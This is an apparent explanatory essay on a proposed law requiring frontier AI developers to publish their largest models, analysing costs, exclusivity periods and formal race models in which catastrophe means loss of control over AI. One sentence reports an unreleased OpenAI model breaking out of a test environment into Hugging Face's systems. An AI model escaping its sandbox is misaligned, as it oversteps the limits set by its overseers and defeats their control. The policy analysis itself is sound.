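# Requiring developers to publish their largest AI models as a way to end the race between them

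## What would a compulsory release law require?

A release mandate would require developers to publish every AI model that takes more than a set amount of money or computing to build, so that anyone could copy and use it. The aim would be to end the race between AI companies by removing the commercial reason to build larger models. A company spends heavily on a larger model because the owner of the best model can charge for access to it. If the law made every such model public, a company would earn nothing from having the best one.

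The main objection is that the law would cut investment and slow the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that most AI products run on. Supporters want this in part, so the two sides could agree on what the law would do and still disagree about whether to pass it.

### What a frontier model costs

A frontier model is one of the most capable and expensive general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, these included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To build one, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process vast amounts of text and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions.

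The cost of a model depends on what one counts. The narrowest count includes only the final training run, which produces the model a company sells. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses figures up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the computing used is rising fivefold. The two cost figures don't fit together well, since three years of 3.5-fold growth would have raised costs about fortyfold. The chart covers only models for which Epoch has published an estimate, so it may well miss the most expensive recent ones. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found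 that costs were growing two- to threefold a year and projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on building models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. By the same method, final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Epoch AI's *The finances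 of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that sum covers everything the company does, not one model.

### What publication hands over

The core of a trained model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it without asking the developer. They are only a file. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, and an ordinary external hard drive could hold them. (Running the model is another matter and takes a great many expensive chips.)

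K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and data. Developers mostly don't. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), because outsiders still cannot see how the developer built the model or what it learned from. The other parts of a release each add something different:

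| Part | What it lets an outsider do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it to new tasks, sell access to it | Any account of how the developer made it |
| Training code | Repeat the procedure on other data or at another size | Knowledge of which settings and data mixtures worked |
| Training details | Skip the failed experiments and build something comparable | The chips to do it with |
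| Training data | Check what shaped the model's answers, or retrain from scratch | The same chips |

The training details may be worth more to a rival company than a model's weights, because they include the methods and results that make models stronger. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went into finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answers could, as Denain and Wu put it, "replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost".

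The argument that publication would end the race depends on full release, meaning that developers publish the weights, training code and training details together. Requiring them to publish the training data too would be awkward, since much of it belongs to other people. Even the strict standard that Stanford HAI favours, the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, accepts a thorough and auditable description of the data instead.

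### The race, and the argument for ending it

In a race dynamic, each developer moves faster or takes more risk than it would if rivals were not threatening to get ahead. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a mild example. OpenAI trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. According to Epoch AI, a larger training effort would have taken more time, and OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of strong market pressure. The same pressure affects safety testing, which also takes time.

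OpenAI foresaw the problem in its 2018 Charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this passage alongside a definition of the collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party believes it gains by defecting. The hazard externality is the part of the danger one developer's speed creates that falls on other people, which the developer has no financial reason to count.

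The case for a release mandate goes in four steps.

Having a leading model earns a developer money. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, in May 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens (word fragments) for its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, more than twenty times the $1.15 price of MiniMax's open-weight M2.5.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses its lead, because any company with servers can sell the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes this already happening to Chinese open-weight models, where competition among hosting companies pushes prices toward the cost of computing. The developer earns the same thin margin as every other host, even though it alone paid for the training.

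If a developer expects to spend billions of dollars on a larger model, and then to earn only what any hosting company could earn from running the published copy, it does better not to build it.

Compulsory release would stop the race. Developers would also have no reason to fear a rival's lead, because the rival could not profit from it and everyone would have access to whatever it built.

The argument depends most on the assumption that developers race for profit. Low profit margins would not deter a government that wants a military advantage or a founder who badly wants to be first.

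### The choices a law would have to make

Compulsory release is not yet law. Anyone drafting such a law would have to settle several questions, and the argument for it could fail on any of them.

The law would need a spending threshold to determine which models must be published. If it were $1 billion, no final training run up to July 2026 would have reached it, going by Poleg's chart. If research and experiments also counted, OpenAI's 2024 spending would have been five times the threshold. But the law would then need a rule for dividing shared research among models, and every company would want to spread it across many models to keep each one below $1 billion.

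A threshold based on training compute is easier to check, and the EU's AI Act already uses one to decide which models get extra scrutiny. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by early 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and most of those will be far behind the frontier by then. A fixed threshold can also miss frontier models. One set just below the compute used to train GPT-4.5 would have missed its successor, GPT-5, which used less.

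The law would also have to specify what developers must publish and on what terms. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat openness as a spectrum, and a developer under a legal duty would look for the least open release that complied. If the law required only the weights, the developer would keep its capability findings to itself, and with them a head start on the next model. The licence matters as much. Kimi K3's licence lets anyone download and adapt the model, but a company that resells access on a large scale needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A mandate that allowed such terms would let the developer keep much of its lead, since the biggest hosts would have to negotiate with it.

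How much a developer can still earn from a lead depends on the exclusive period, the time between a model's first commercial use and its publication, when only its developer can sell it. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) suggest one to three months in *Position*, but they want developers to publish small replicas of their frontier models, not the models themselves. For a full release, the exclusive period may need to be short to have much effect. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open Chinese models to be four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. If the gap is similar for other kinds of work, a law that allowed a year's exclusivity would mostly force developers to publish models that free ones had already overtaken, and would change little.

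The most uncomfortable choice is whether the law should cover models that a company uses only internally. Such models already exist, and one of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had not been released. If the duty to publish begins with the first sale, as in the scheme of Upadhyay and colleagues, a developer can continue the race out of sight by keeping its strongest model in-house, using it for research, and selling a weaker one made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Starting the duty when training ends would prevent this, but it would also force developers to publish models they may have thought too dangerous to sell.

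### Where the idea stands

As of early December 2026, no law anywhere appears to require developers to release their models, and no bill appears to propose it. The closest thing to an explicit proposal is a student-style debating motion, DebateOS's *Motion of the day* (2026), which argues that the public should get the models because companies trained them on text the public wrote, not that release would end the race. According to its background note, no major regulator has seriously proposed full open-sourcing. A practice site for debaters is a weak source, but nothing contradicts the claim.

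Bills that sound similar would require less. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would force the leading labs "to open up their models". The draft would require published safety plans, disclosure of risk assessments and independent audits every six months, but the weights would stay private. An earlier House bill, described in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, would have required companies to disclose their data sources and computing power, and would have exempted fully open-source models. The Manhattan Institute would tie scheduled open-weight releases to an antitrust exemption that labs could decline.

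The incentive effect has advocates, but they describe it in markets where release is voluntary. Silicon Continent argues that open-weight models cap what frontier developers can charge, so users capture most of the new value, but it denies that this makes the labs unprofitable. Denain and Wu examine a related question, how cheaply a follower can catch up, and call the evidence from three companies inconclusive. Neither source suggests requiring developers to publish their models.

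The prominent American dispute over open weights in 2026 was about restricting them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it came close to the best American systems. Within a week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable, which a Moonshot executive had already denied. By then the Treasury Secretary had also raised the possibility of sanctions. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which, SiliconANGLE reported, would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

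The industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as a clear attempt to head off a ban or limits. The letter asks the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It does not ask the government to make publication compulsory, and it concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. The first version had 25 signatories, and by September there were more than 250, according to Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*.

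OpenAI was among the early additions to the signatories, which suggests that the letter required little of companies that sell closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposed to open models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells the chips that open models run on.

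The letter's signatories favour open weights because they expect competition and follow-on innovation (new work by others that builds on an existing technology) to speed AI up, whereas the case for a release mandate is that publication would slow it down. Both could be right, because while release is voluntary, a company can publish one model and still pursue a lead with another that it keeps closed. Only a rule binding every developer would remove that option. Congress has not moved toward such a rule. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), the bill it advanced in September would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

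## Why would compulsory release weaken the incentive to build larger models?

In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) guessed that open models make AI companies race less hard, contrary to what some people say, and checked the guess with a few lines of algebra. Her model covers developers who publish voluntarily. It also applies to a release mandate with one change, which makes the effect much stronger.

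### One company against a free model

Suppose a customer gets f(x) dollars of value a day from an AI model that cost x dollars to train. Models that cost more to train are worth more, so f rises with x. The best open model cost x dollars to train, and anyone can use it for free. One company trains a closed model at a higher cost, y, and sells access to it.

The customer already has f(x) for free and will pay only for the difference. With n identical customers over m days, the company takes in

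n · m · (f(y) − f(x))

Good free models make closed models less profitable, because customers will pay only for the extra value a closed model gives them. A closed model worth $2 a day to a customer earns $1.50 a day when the free alternative is worth 50 cents, but only 50 cents when the alternative is worth $1.50.

But a race is about whether to build a larger model than the one you have. Say the company already owns y and is thinking about z, which costs more. Upgrading brings in n·m·(f(z) − f(x)) and standing still brings in n·m·(f(y) − f(x)). Subtract one from the other and the free model cancels out:

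n · m · (f(z) − f(y))

If a strong, free open model already exists and isn't expected to improve, it costs a company the same amount whether or not the company upgrades its own model. It therefore gives the company no reason to skip the next upgrade.

The answer changes if the company expects the free model to improve. Let the best open model stay at x for k days and then jump to x′, which beats the company's current model y but not the planned z. A company that stands still earns n·k·(f(y) − f(x)) and then nothing, because its customers leave for the free model on day k. A company that upgrades at once earns n·k·(f(z) − f(x)) in the first stretch and n·(m − k)·(f(z) − f(x′)) in the second. The gain from upgrading is now

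n · k · (f(z) − f(y)) + n · (m − k) · (f(z) − f(x′))

The company's gain from building a larger model is smaller than before by n·(m − k)·(f(x′) − f(y)). The gain shrinks only if the open model overtakes y, the model the company already sells. If the open model improves but stays behind y, its term cancels out again and the gain is unchanged.

In this model, better open releases either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. jessicata doesn't find this surprising, since intellectual property law exists to reward people for producing things, and open content makes intellectual property worth less.

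### When the developer's own model becomes the free one

While release is voluntary, a company can avoid competing with free models by training one that open models can't match yet. A mandate removes that option because the company's own best model becomes free. jessicata's post doesn't cover this case, so the extension below is not from the post, and its numbers are invented.

Let L be the exclusive period in days. Until day L the company charges its premium over the best free model. On day L its own model joins the free ones, and the premium falls to f(y) − f(y), which is zero. Its profit on a model that cost y is

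n · L · (f(y) − f(x)) − y

The extra income from choosing a larger model z over y is n·L·(f(z) − f(y)), where L is the length of the exclusive period, so shortening that period reduces the extra income proportionally. A free rival model doesn't have this effect, because it reduces the income from both models by the same amount.

Suppose a developer with 10 million customers can build one of two models. Model A costs $1 billion and is worth $0.50 a day more to each customer than the best free model, so it brings in $5 million a day. Model B costs $2 billion, is worth $0.80 a day more, and brings in $8 million a day. Assume that either would sell for a year without compulsory release, and that nobody else publishes anything better in that time.

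| Exclusive period | Profit on A | Profit on B | What the developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | $0.825 billion | $0.92 billion | B |
| 250 days | $0.25 billion | zero | A |
| 180 days | −$0.10 billion | −$0.56 billion | Neither |
| None | −$1 billion | −$2 billion | Neither |

The smaller model, A, earns back its cost in 200 days, and the larger model, B, in 250. But B costs $1 billion more than A and earns only $3 million more a day, so the extra cost takes about 333 days to recover. If the law requires release sooner than that, the developer will build A instead of B, and if it requires release in less than 200 days, the developer will build neither.

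In this example, shortening the period before release makes the larger model unprofitable first, because B costs twice as much as A but earns only 1.6 times the premium. If B were instead worth $1.20 a day more than the free model, it would pay for itself in 167 days. A 180-day period would then make B the only model worth building, and with a period under 167 days neither would be. A shorter period never makes the developer prefer a larger model, whatever the shape of f, because it reduces the extra income but not the extra cost. If returns don't diminish, however, shortening the period might have no effect until it reaches a threshold below which no model is worth building.

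The example also assumes that the mandate covers both models. If it applied only above $1.5 billion, A could stay closed and earn its $0.825 billion over the year. B would need 353 days of exclusivity to beat that, so with any shorter period the developer would stay just under the threshold and build A. Supporters who want to slow the frontier and spare smaller models should like this result. But a mandate that worked this way would cause very little to be published, since few developers would build anything it covered.

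### Setting the exclusive period

The exclusive period works like a very short patent. A regulator could lengthen it to make the law gentler, or set it to zero to try to stop developers from building the largest models. Choosing the right length in between is harder than the table suggests.

The AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap between open and closed models covered only hacking tasks, but broader estimates are about as short. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put it at about six months and noted that it had held for several years. On either figure, open models would catch up before a 250-day period ended, so the required release would come too late to matter.

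These estimates also give reason to doubt the invented numbers. A six-month lead roughly matches the 180-day row, where nobody builds, but in practice companies keep training larger models. Either a real lead earns far more per day than in the example, or developers receive money for reasons the formula leaves out.

A fixed period before release also deters less as the market grows. If the number of customers doubles to 20 million, A pays for itself in 100 days and B in 125, and B becomes the better choice from 167 days on. A 180-day rule that used to make both models unprofitable would then favor building the larger one. The regulator would have to keep shortening the period as AI use spread. Only a period of zero avoids this problem, because zero days of sales earn nothing however many customers there are.

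Developers would also try to earn more from each day of exclusivity. Moonshot gave itself a short exclusive period with Kimi K3, promising to release the weights 11 days after launch. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launch because demand had swamped its computing capacity. It therefore lost sales during the exclusive period. A developer facing a legal deadline would have good reason to secure enough chips before launch, since it would have no later chance to charge the customers it turned away.

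A developer required to publish its model might also raise its prices. In jessicata's model, the company charges the full premium from the first day, so it cannot raise its price further. Real sellers often hold prices down early to win customers they hope to keep, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a full-openness requirement affects this strategy. In its model, a developer sells access to a firm that builds an application on top (the deployer), and a new developer offers the deployer an alternative in a second period. The deployer learns to adapt the first model cheaply by using it, which gives it a reason to stay. Openness gives it less reason to stay, because what the first developer publishes also makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt.

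When the learning effect is strong enough, the first developer does best with a low fee and partial openness. Under a full-openness rule, at least in the range of cases that Xu and colleagues study, it can no longer keep the deployer for the second period, so it charges a high fee in the first. Using the values behind one of their charts and a learning effect of 0.25, their formulas give a fee that rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort to adapt the model falls from about 5.1 to 3.1, while the developer's total income falls only from 9.0 to 7.8.

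This loss is much milder than the one in the table above. In the first period, the developer in their model remains the only seller, even of a fully open model. They also hold the capability of the AI models fixed, so their result has no bearing on whether anyone would build a larger one. It does suggest that a developer can recover some of the lost income by charging more while it is the only seller.

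### Customers who differ, and models that cost money to run

This argument depends on customers paying for the best available model, and companies behave as if they will. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that the further a model outperforms its rivals, the less likely its developer is to release it openly.

Customers aren't identical, though. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that businesses can use cheap open models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and keep premium models for their hardest problems. One investor expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. jessicata notes that this variation tends to cut revenue, because one price can't suit everybody. Suppose a million of the 10 million customers would pay $5 a day for B's advantage and the rest would pay about 33 cents. The average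 is still $0.80, but the best single price is now $5, which brings in $5 million a day, down from $8 million. B then takes 400 days to pay for itself. A developer that can charge different customers different prices would recover much of the lost revenue.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) disputes the claim by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". Stout argues that if customers keep paying for frontier models, free substitutes pose little threat, and if they stop, customers have decided that the frontier wasn't worth the price. According to Stout, Ball can't believe both that the frontier is very valuable and that open weights will end the investment needed to reach it.

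In jessicata's terms, revenue is the premium multiplied by the number of days it lasts, so a frontier model could be worth a great deal for four months and nothing after that. Stout's reply also applies only to open models that trail the frontier. If a mandate allowed no exclusive period, the frontier model itself would be free, and customers would have nothing better to pay for.

The post also leaves out the cost of running a model, on the grounds that it tends to be small next to revenue. That assumption now looks wrong. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that AI companies' running costs, unlike those of most software companies, rise with sales. Its illustration is a company that spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar it earns. Open models also cost money to run, so equal running costs would leave the premium unchanged, but larger models often cost more. If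 B cost an extra 20 cents per customer per day, it would clear $6 million a day and need 333 days to recover its training cost, up from 250.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *[Idea to reduce investment in large training runs]*, argues that investors pay for big training runs only if the developer can charge more than the cost of computing, either because its model is uniquely good or because customers don't want to rewrite software they built around it. The second reason can still hold after the model is published. In the example, A loses $0.1 billion under a 180-day exclusive period, but would break even if about 11% of its customers kept paying the old premium for the rest of the year. With no exclusive period, 55% would have to pay extra for A to break even, though they could get the same thing elsewhere and would never have had time to become locked in. Developers would keep some other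 income, such as fees for hosting their own published models, but this mostly affects how much investment would survive.

### Companies that don't follow the arithmetic

Commenters on jessicata's post mostly doubted that AI companies are such strict profit maximisers. One pointed out that people who succeed in starting a company tend to believe strongly in their own ability to succeed. They would take a long time to slow their training runs after learning that money is hard to make, and in the meantime the free models would push them to go faster to stay ahead.

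Founders' overconfidence is a good reason to doubt that voluntary open models slow anyone down quickly, but it is a weaker objection to a mandate. Under a mandate that allows a 180-day exclusive period, a founder who overrates A's premium by half will expect to recover the cost in 133 days and will build the model, even though 180 days is too short to recover it. A strict mandate with no exclusive period leaves no premium to overrate, so even a founder who is confident of staying ahead has no reason to expect a profit from it.

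Most founders also need outside investment. Interconnects, which supports open models and agrees with Ball on this point, argues that lower margins reduce training budgets in two ways: labs have less profit to reinvest, and investors expect the companies to be worth less and so put less into the next funding round. It doesn't expect either effect to be strong enough to remove OpenAI and Anthropic from the ranks of the most valuable companies. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball thinks open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do, but slow progress at the frontier. He works for a company that sells closed models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Interconnects has a different reason to accept it, because it thinks the slowdown would be good for society.

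Another commenter imagined a company that would rather not push the frontier. With no free competition, it earns enough from its current model and holds back. As more openness brings free models closer to its own, it has to build the strongest model it can. If they catch up completely, it goes bankrupt and stops building models.

One commenter replied that this requires a company that values each further increase in its lead less than the last, and so aims to be only slightly better than the open model. jessicata thought that if the company's dislike of advancing the frontier grew in proportion to its lead, this would only scale down revenue and leave her conclusion unchanged. The commenter accepted that the argument needs something nonlinear.

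Bankruptcy seems to me exactly that sort of nonlinearity, and a mandate with a moderate exclusive period could bring it about.

A company that could have earned income from model A for years loses that income on the day A becomes free, and must then build something new or close. Suppose a small improvement on A costs $0.2 billion and is worth 10 cents a day more to each customer. With a 250-day exclusive period, the improvement earns $0.25 billion, just enough to justify the work, and then the company has to improve the model again. With no exclusive period, the next model wouldn't keep the company in business either.

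The objection about prestige is harder to answer. A third commenter described a developer who would like AI to slow down but also likes having the best open model, and who therefore releases its next one sooner when a rival publishes something great. Profit plays little part in this, so removing it doesn't help much. jessicata lists prestige and recruitment among the things her model omits. A mandate might even intensify the competition, since every developer's best model would be public.

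A start-up that depends on investors probably couldn't spend $2 billion on a model it had to publish. Google and Meta could pay for one with money from their other businesses, and Habibi found that large technology companies are more likely than others to open their models. Governments might also pay, for strategic reasons.

The same commenter said that people who talk about race dynamics often mean the speed of progress, and especially how much open models help others to train new ones. The post leaves this out as well, and it matters more under a full release. Once A is public, B is worth only 30 cents a day more than the best free model, so it brings in $3 million a day and takes 667 days to recover its $2 billion cost. But if A's published methods cut the cost of building B to $0.9 billion, 300 days would be enough. A one-year exclusive period, too short at the original cost, would then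 be long enough for B to go ahead, though a 250-day period would still be too short.

### More than one company

jessicata calls her assumption of a single closed developer flawed. If two companies sold equally good models, each would undercut the other until the price approached zero. In practice their models are good at different things, so she treats each speciality as a small monopoly.

The law would weaken the incentive further if rivals also had to publish. Suppose the developer builds B with a full year of exclusivity, and a rival's A becomes free on day 100. B earns $8 million a day until then and $3 million a day afterwards, about $1.6 billion in all. The developer loses $0.4 billion, compared with the $0.92 billion profit in the table.

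A model of a single company also can't include the fear of coming second. Another forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, discusses that fear among states competing to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. It argues that if the loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner doesn't keep its lead for long and the loser isn't shut out for long, so both have less reason to race. Compulsory release would have much the same effect on companies, without the theft. Whoever came second would get the winner's model, code and training details on day L, and so would lose less by being slower.

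## What do formal models of a race say about sharing everything?

If sharing removes the pressure from a race, developers could agree to share without a law. Some publish their models, but the leaders rarely publish their best ones. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) explain this in *Why Open Source?* with a formal model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Why the leader stays closed

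Each developer has a position in the race, d, which measures its scientific progress. If developer i opens its model, it moves forward by δᵢ, because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and want to join the company. Each rival j moves forward by Δᵢⱼ, because it can study the model and build on it. A developer cares only about the gap between itself and its strongest rival. If everyone else is closed, it does at least as well by opening when

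δᵢ ≥ max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − max(dⱼ)

where each maximum runs over its rivals. The right-hand side is how far the front-running rival's position moves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers stand at 100, 95 and 80 points, and that publishing a model gains its owner 3 points. The leader's model is worth 8 points to each rival, so if the leader publishes it, the leader and the runner-up both end up at 103 and the leader loses its lead. The third developer's model is weaker, worth 5 points to the runner-up and only 1 to the leader. If the third developer publishes it, that developer moves to 83, the leader to 101 and the runner-up to 100. The third developer is then 18 points behind the leader instead of 20, so it benefits from publishing.

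The third developer loses nothing by helping the runner-up, as long as the runner-up stays behind the leader. If its model would add 10 points to the runner-up's position, a full release would put the runner-up in front at 105 and leave the third developer 22 points behind. It would do best to open a little over half of its model, just enough for the runner-up to draw level with the leader. Mladenovic and colleagues allow for this kind of partial openness and give open weights as an example.

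Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern with a different model in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In it, a developer shares revenue with a company that adapts its AI model to a special purpose, and the developer gives up part of that revenue if it opens the AI model. The better the AI model is to begin with, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed, because it sells well without anybody else's improvements. The leading developer is therefore the least likely to open its AI model voluntarily, even though supporters of a mandate most want that one published.

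If a law makes all three developers open their models, and the runner-up's model is worth 5 points to each of the others, the leader ends at 109, the runner-up at 111 and the third developer at 96. The leader loses its place, which is reason enough for it to oppose the law, but all three developers have moved forward. In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, each developer's own research progress is fixed, so publication can only add to it, and no developer can respond by doing less research. They also count total scientific progress as the social good, and mention mandatory disclosure only as a possible use of their work. A model would have to let developers choose their speed to show whether a law would slow any of them down.

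### A race in which the labs choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of a race between labs, including a case in which every lab publishes everything. It belongs to the same line of work as a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe.

Three labs enter a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout, each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, a constant share of its choosing into capability research, and the rest into serving customers. If the labs put 50% into research, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

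Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and the speed of progress rises with the square root of the computing power spent on research. A lab therefore has to cut its research share drastically to slow down much. Halving that share from 50% to 25% delays it by only about four months.

Each lab's work carries a risk of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as a loss of control over AI. Part of the risk comes from keeping a model of a given strength in use, and it accumulates each month. The rest comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay allows more safety research to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

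A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them. If there is none, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds without settling the matter. A month's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A lab's payoff is

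e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Π · p + B)

H is the danger added up over the whole takeoff and averaged across the labs, so the first term is the chance that everyone survives. T is the lab's arrival time, and r is its monthly discount rate, 0.25%. Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is the value of the lab's business without the prize.

### The hurdle for one more month

A lab accepts another month of delay only if it improves safety enough. Gan calls the reduction in total danger from that extra month of delay the "value of a month."

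Take one of the three labs, and suppose it could arrive a month sooner. Its frontier carries a third of the industry's danger, so it counts a third of the value of a month as the cost. It gains 0.25% from having its money earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. It therefore keeps speeding up until a third of the value of a month reaches 2.75%, which means a full value of about 8.3%. For any number of labs N, the hurdle is

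Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ is the contest sensitivity, 0.075 a month, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end, set at one half. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, the hazard externality for 0.5, and discounting for 0.25.

A common rule sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under this rule, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25% a month, because the labs move together, so speed doesn't change anyone's chance of the prize, and the industry takes all of the danger into account. A racing lab requires 33 times as much safety for each month it waits.

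| | Share of computing on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest kept, hazard externality removed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality kept, contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival times; the other figures are Gan's own.)

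Racing at 50% requires both the contest and the hazard externality. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from the contest. The effect attributed to each force therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes 39%.

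Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then allows 0.72% research and lowers the risk to 3.8%. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest matters less here. It accounts for 69% of the gap when taken first and 20% when taken second.

Labs race harder when there are more of them. Each lab puts 11% of its computing into research when there are two labs, and 95%, the maximum, when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect when an industry divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms: total speed rises, and so does the risk. In Gan's version, each new lab brings its own computing power, and the result holds less generally. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, more labs still raise the total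 risk in the cases Gan calculates, but the labs don't always race harder.

In the model, one lab slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If it cuts the share it puts into capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The model's labs would not slow down under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence either, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Even if it led every lab in the model to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by putting 75% into capability research, and the risk would still be 54%.

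### Publishing every finding at once

If every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, the labs all share one frontier, and any lab's research moves it forward for everybody.

Sharing everything ends the race, because no lab can finish before the others. Each has a one in three chance of winning the prize, whatever it does.

Sharing everything also removes the hazard externality. When frontiers are separate, a lab that arrives a month sooner keeps the whole benefit of being early and adds danger only through its own work. When the frontier is shared, a lab that arrives a month sooner also brings everyone else's arrival forward by a month, which adds the full month's danger. The lab now weighs all of the danger against a gain of 0.25%, whereas before it weighed a third of the danger against a gain of 2.75%.

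This is the same hurdle as under the common rule, so the labs slow to the coordinated pace without a regulator setting any lab's research share. Gan proves this as Proposition 3. The condition doesn't depend on the number of labs or the size of the prize.

In jessicata's algebra, lost profit holds developers back and danger plays no part. The labs in Gan's model never run short of money, but they slow down because they fear a catastrophe and no longer gain anything by getting ahead. A release mandate could slow developers in either way, which helps the case for it, but the two mechanisms have different weaknesses.

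### How worried the labs have to be

Proposition 3 leaves fear of catastrophe as the only brake. If the labs see little danger, they won't slow down however much they share.

Gan takes the model's main inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offered them "for the sake of example", not as estimates. These are the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and a 40% risk under strict safety rules. The 40% determines how productive safety research is in the model. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that labs race this fast.

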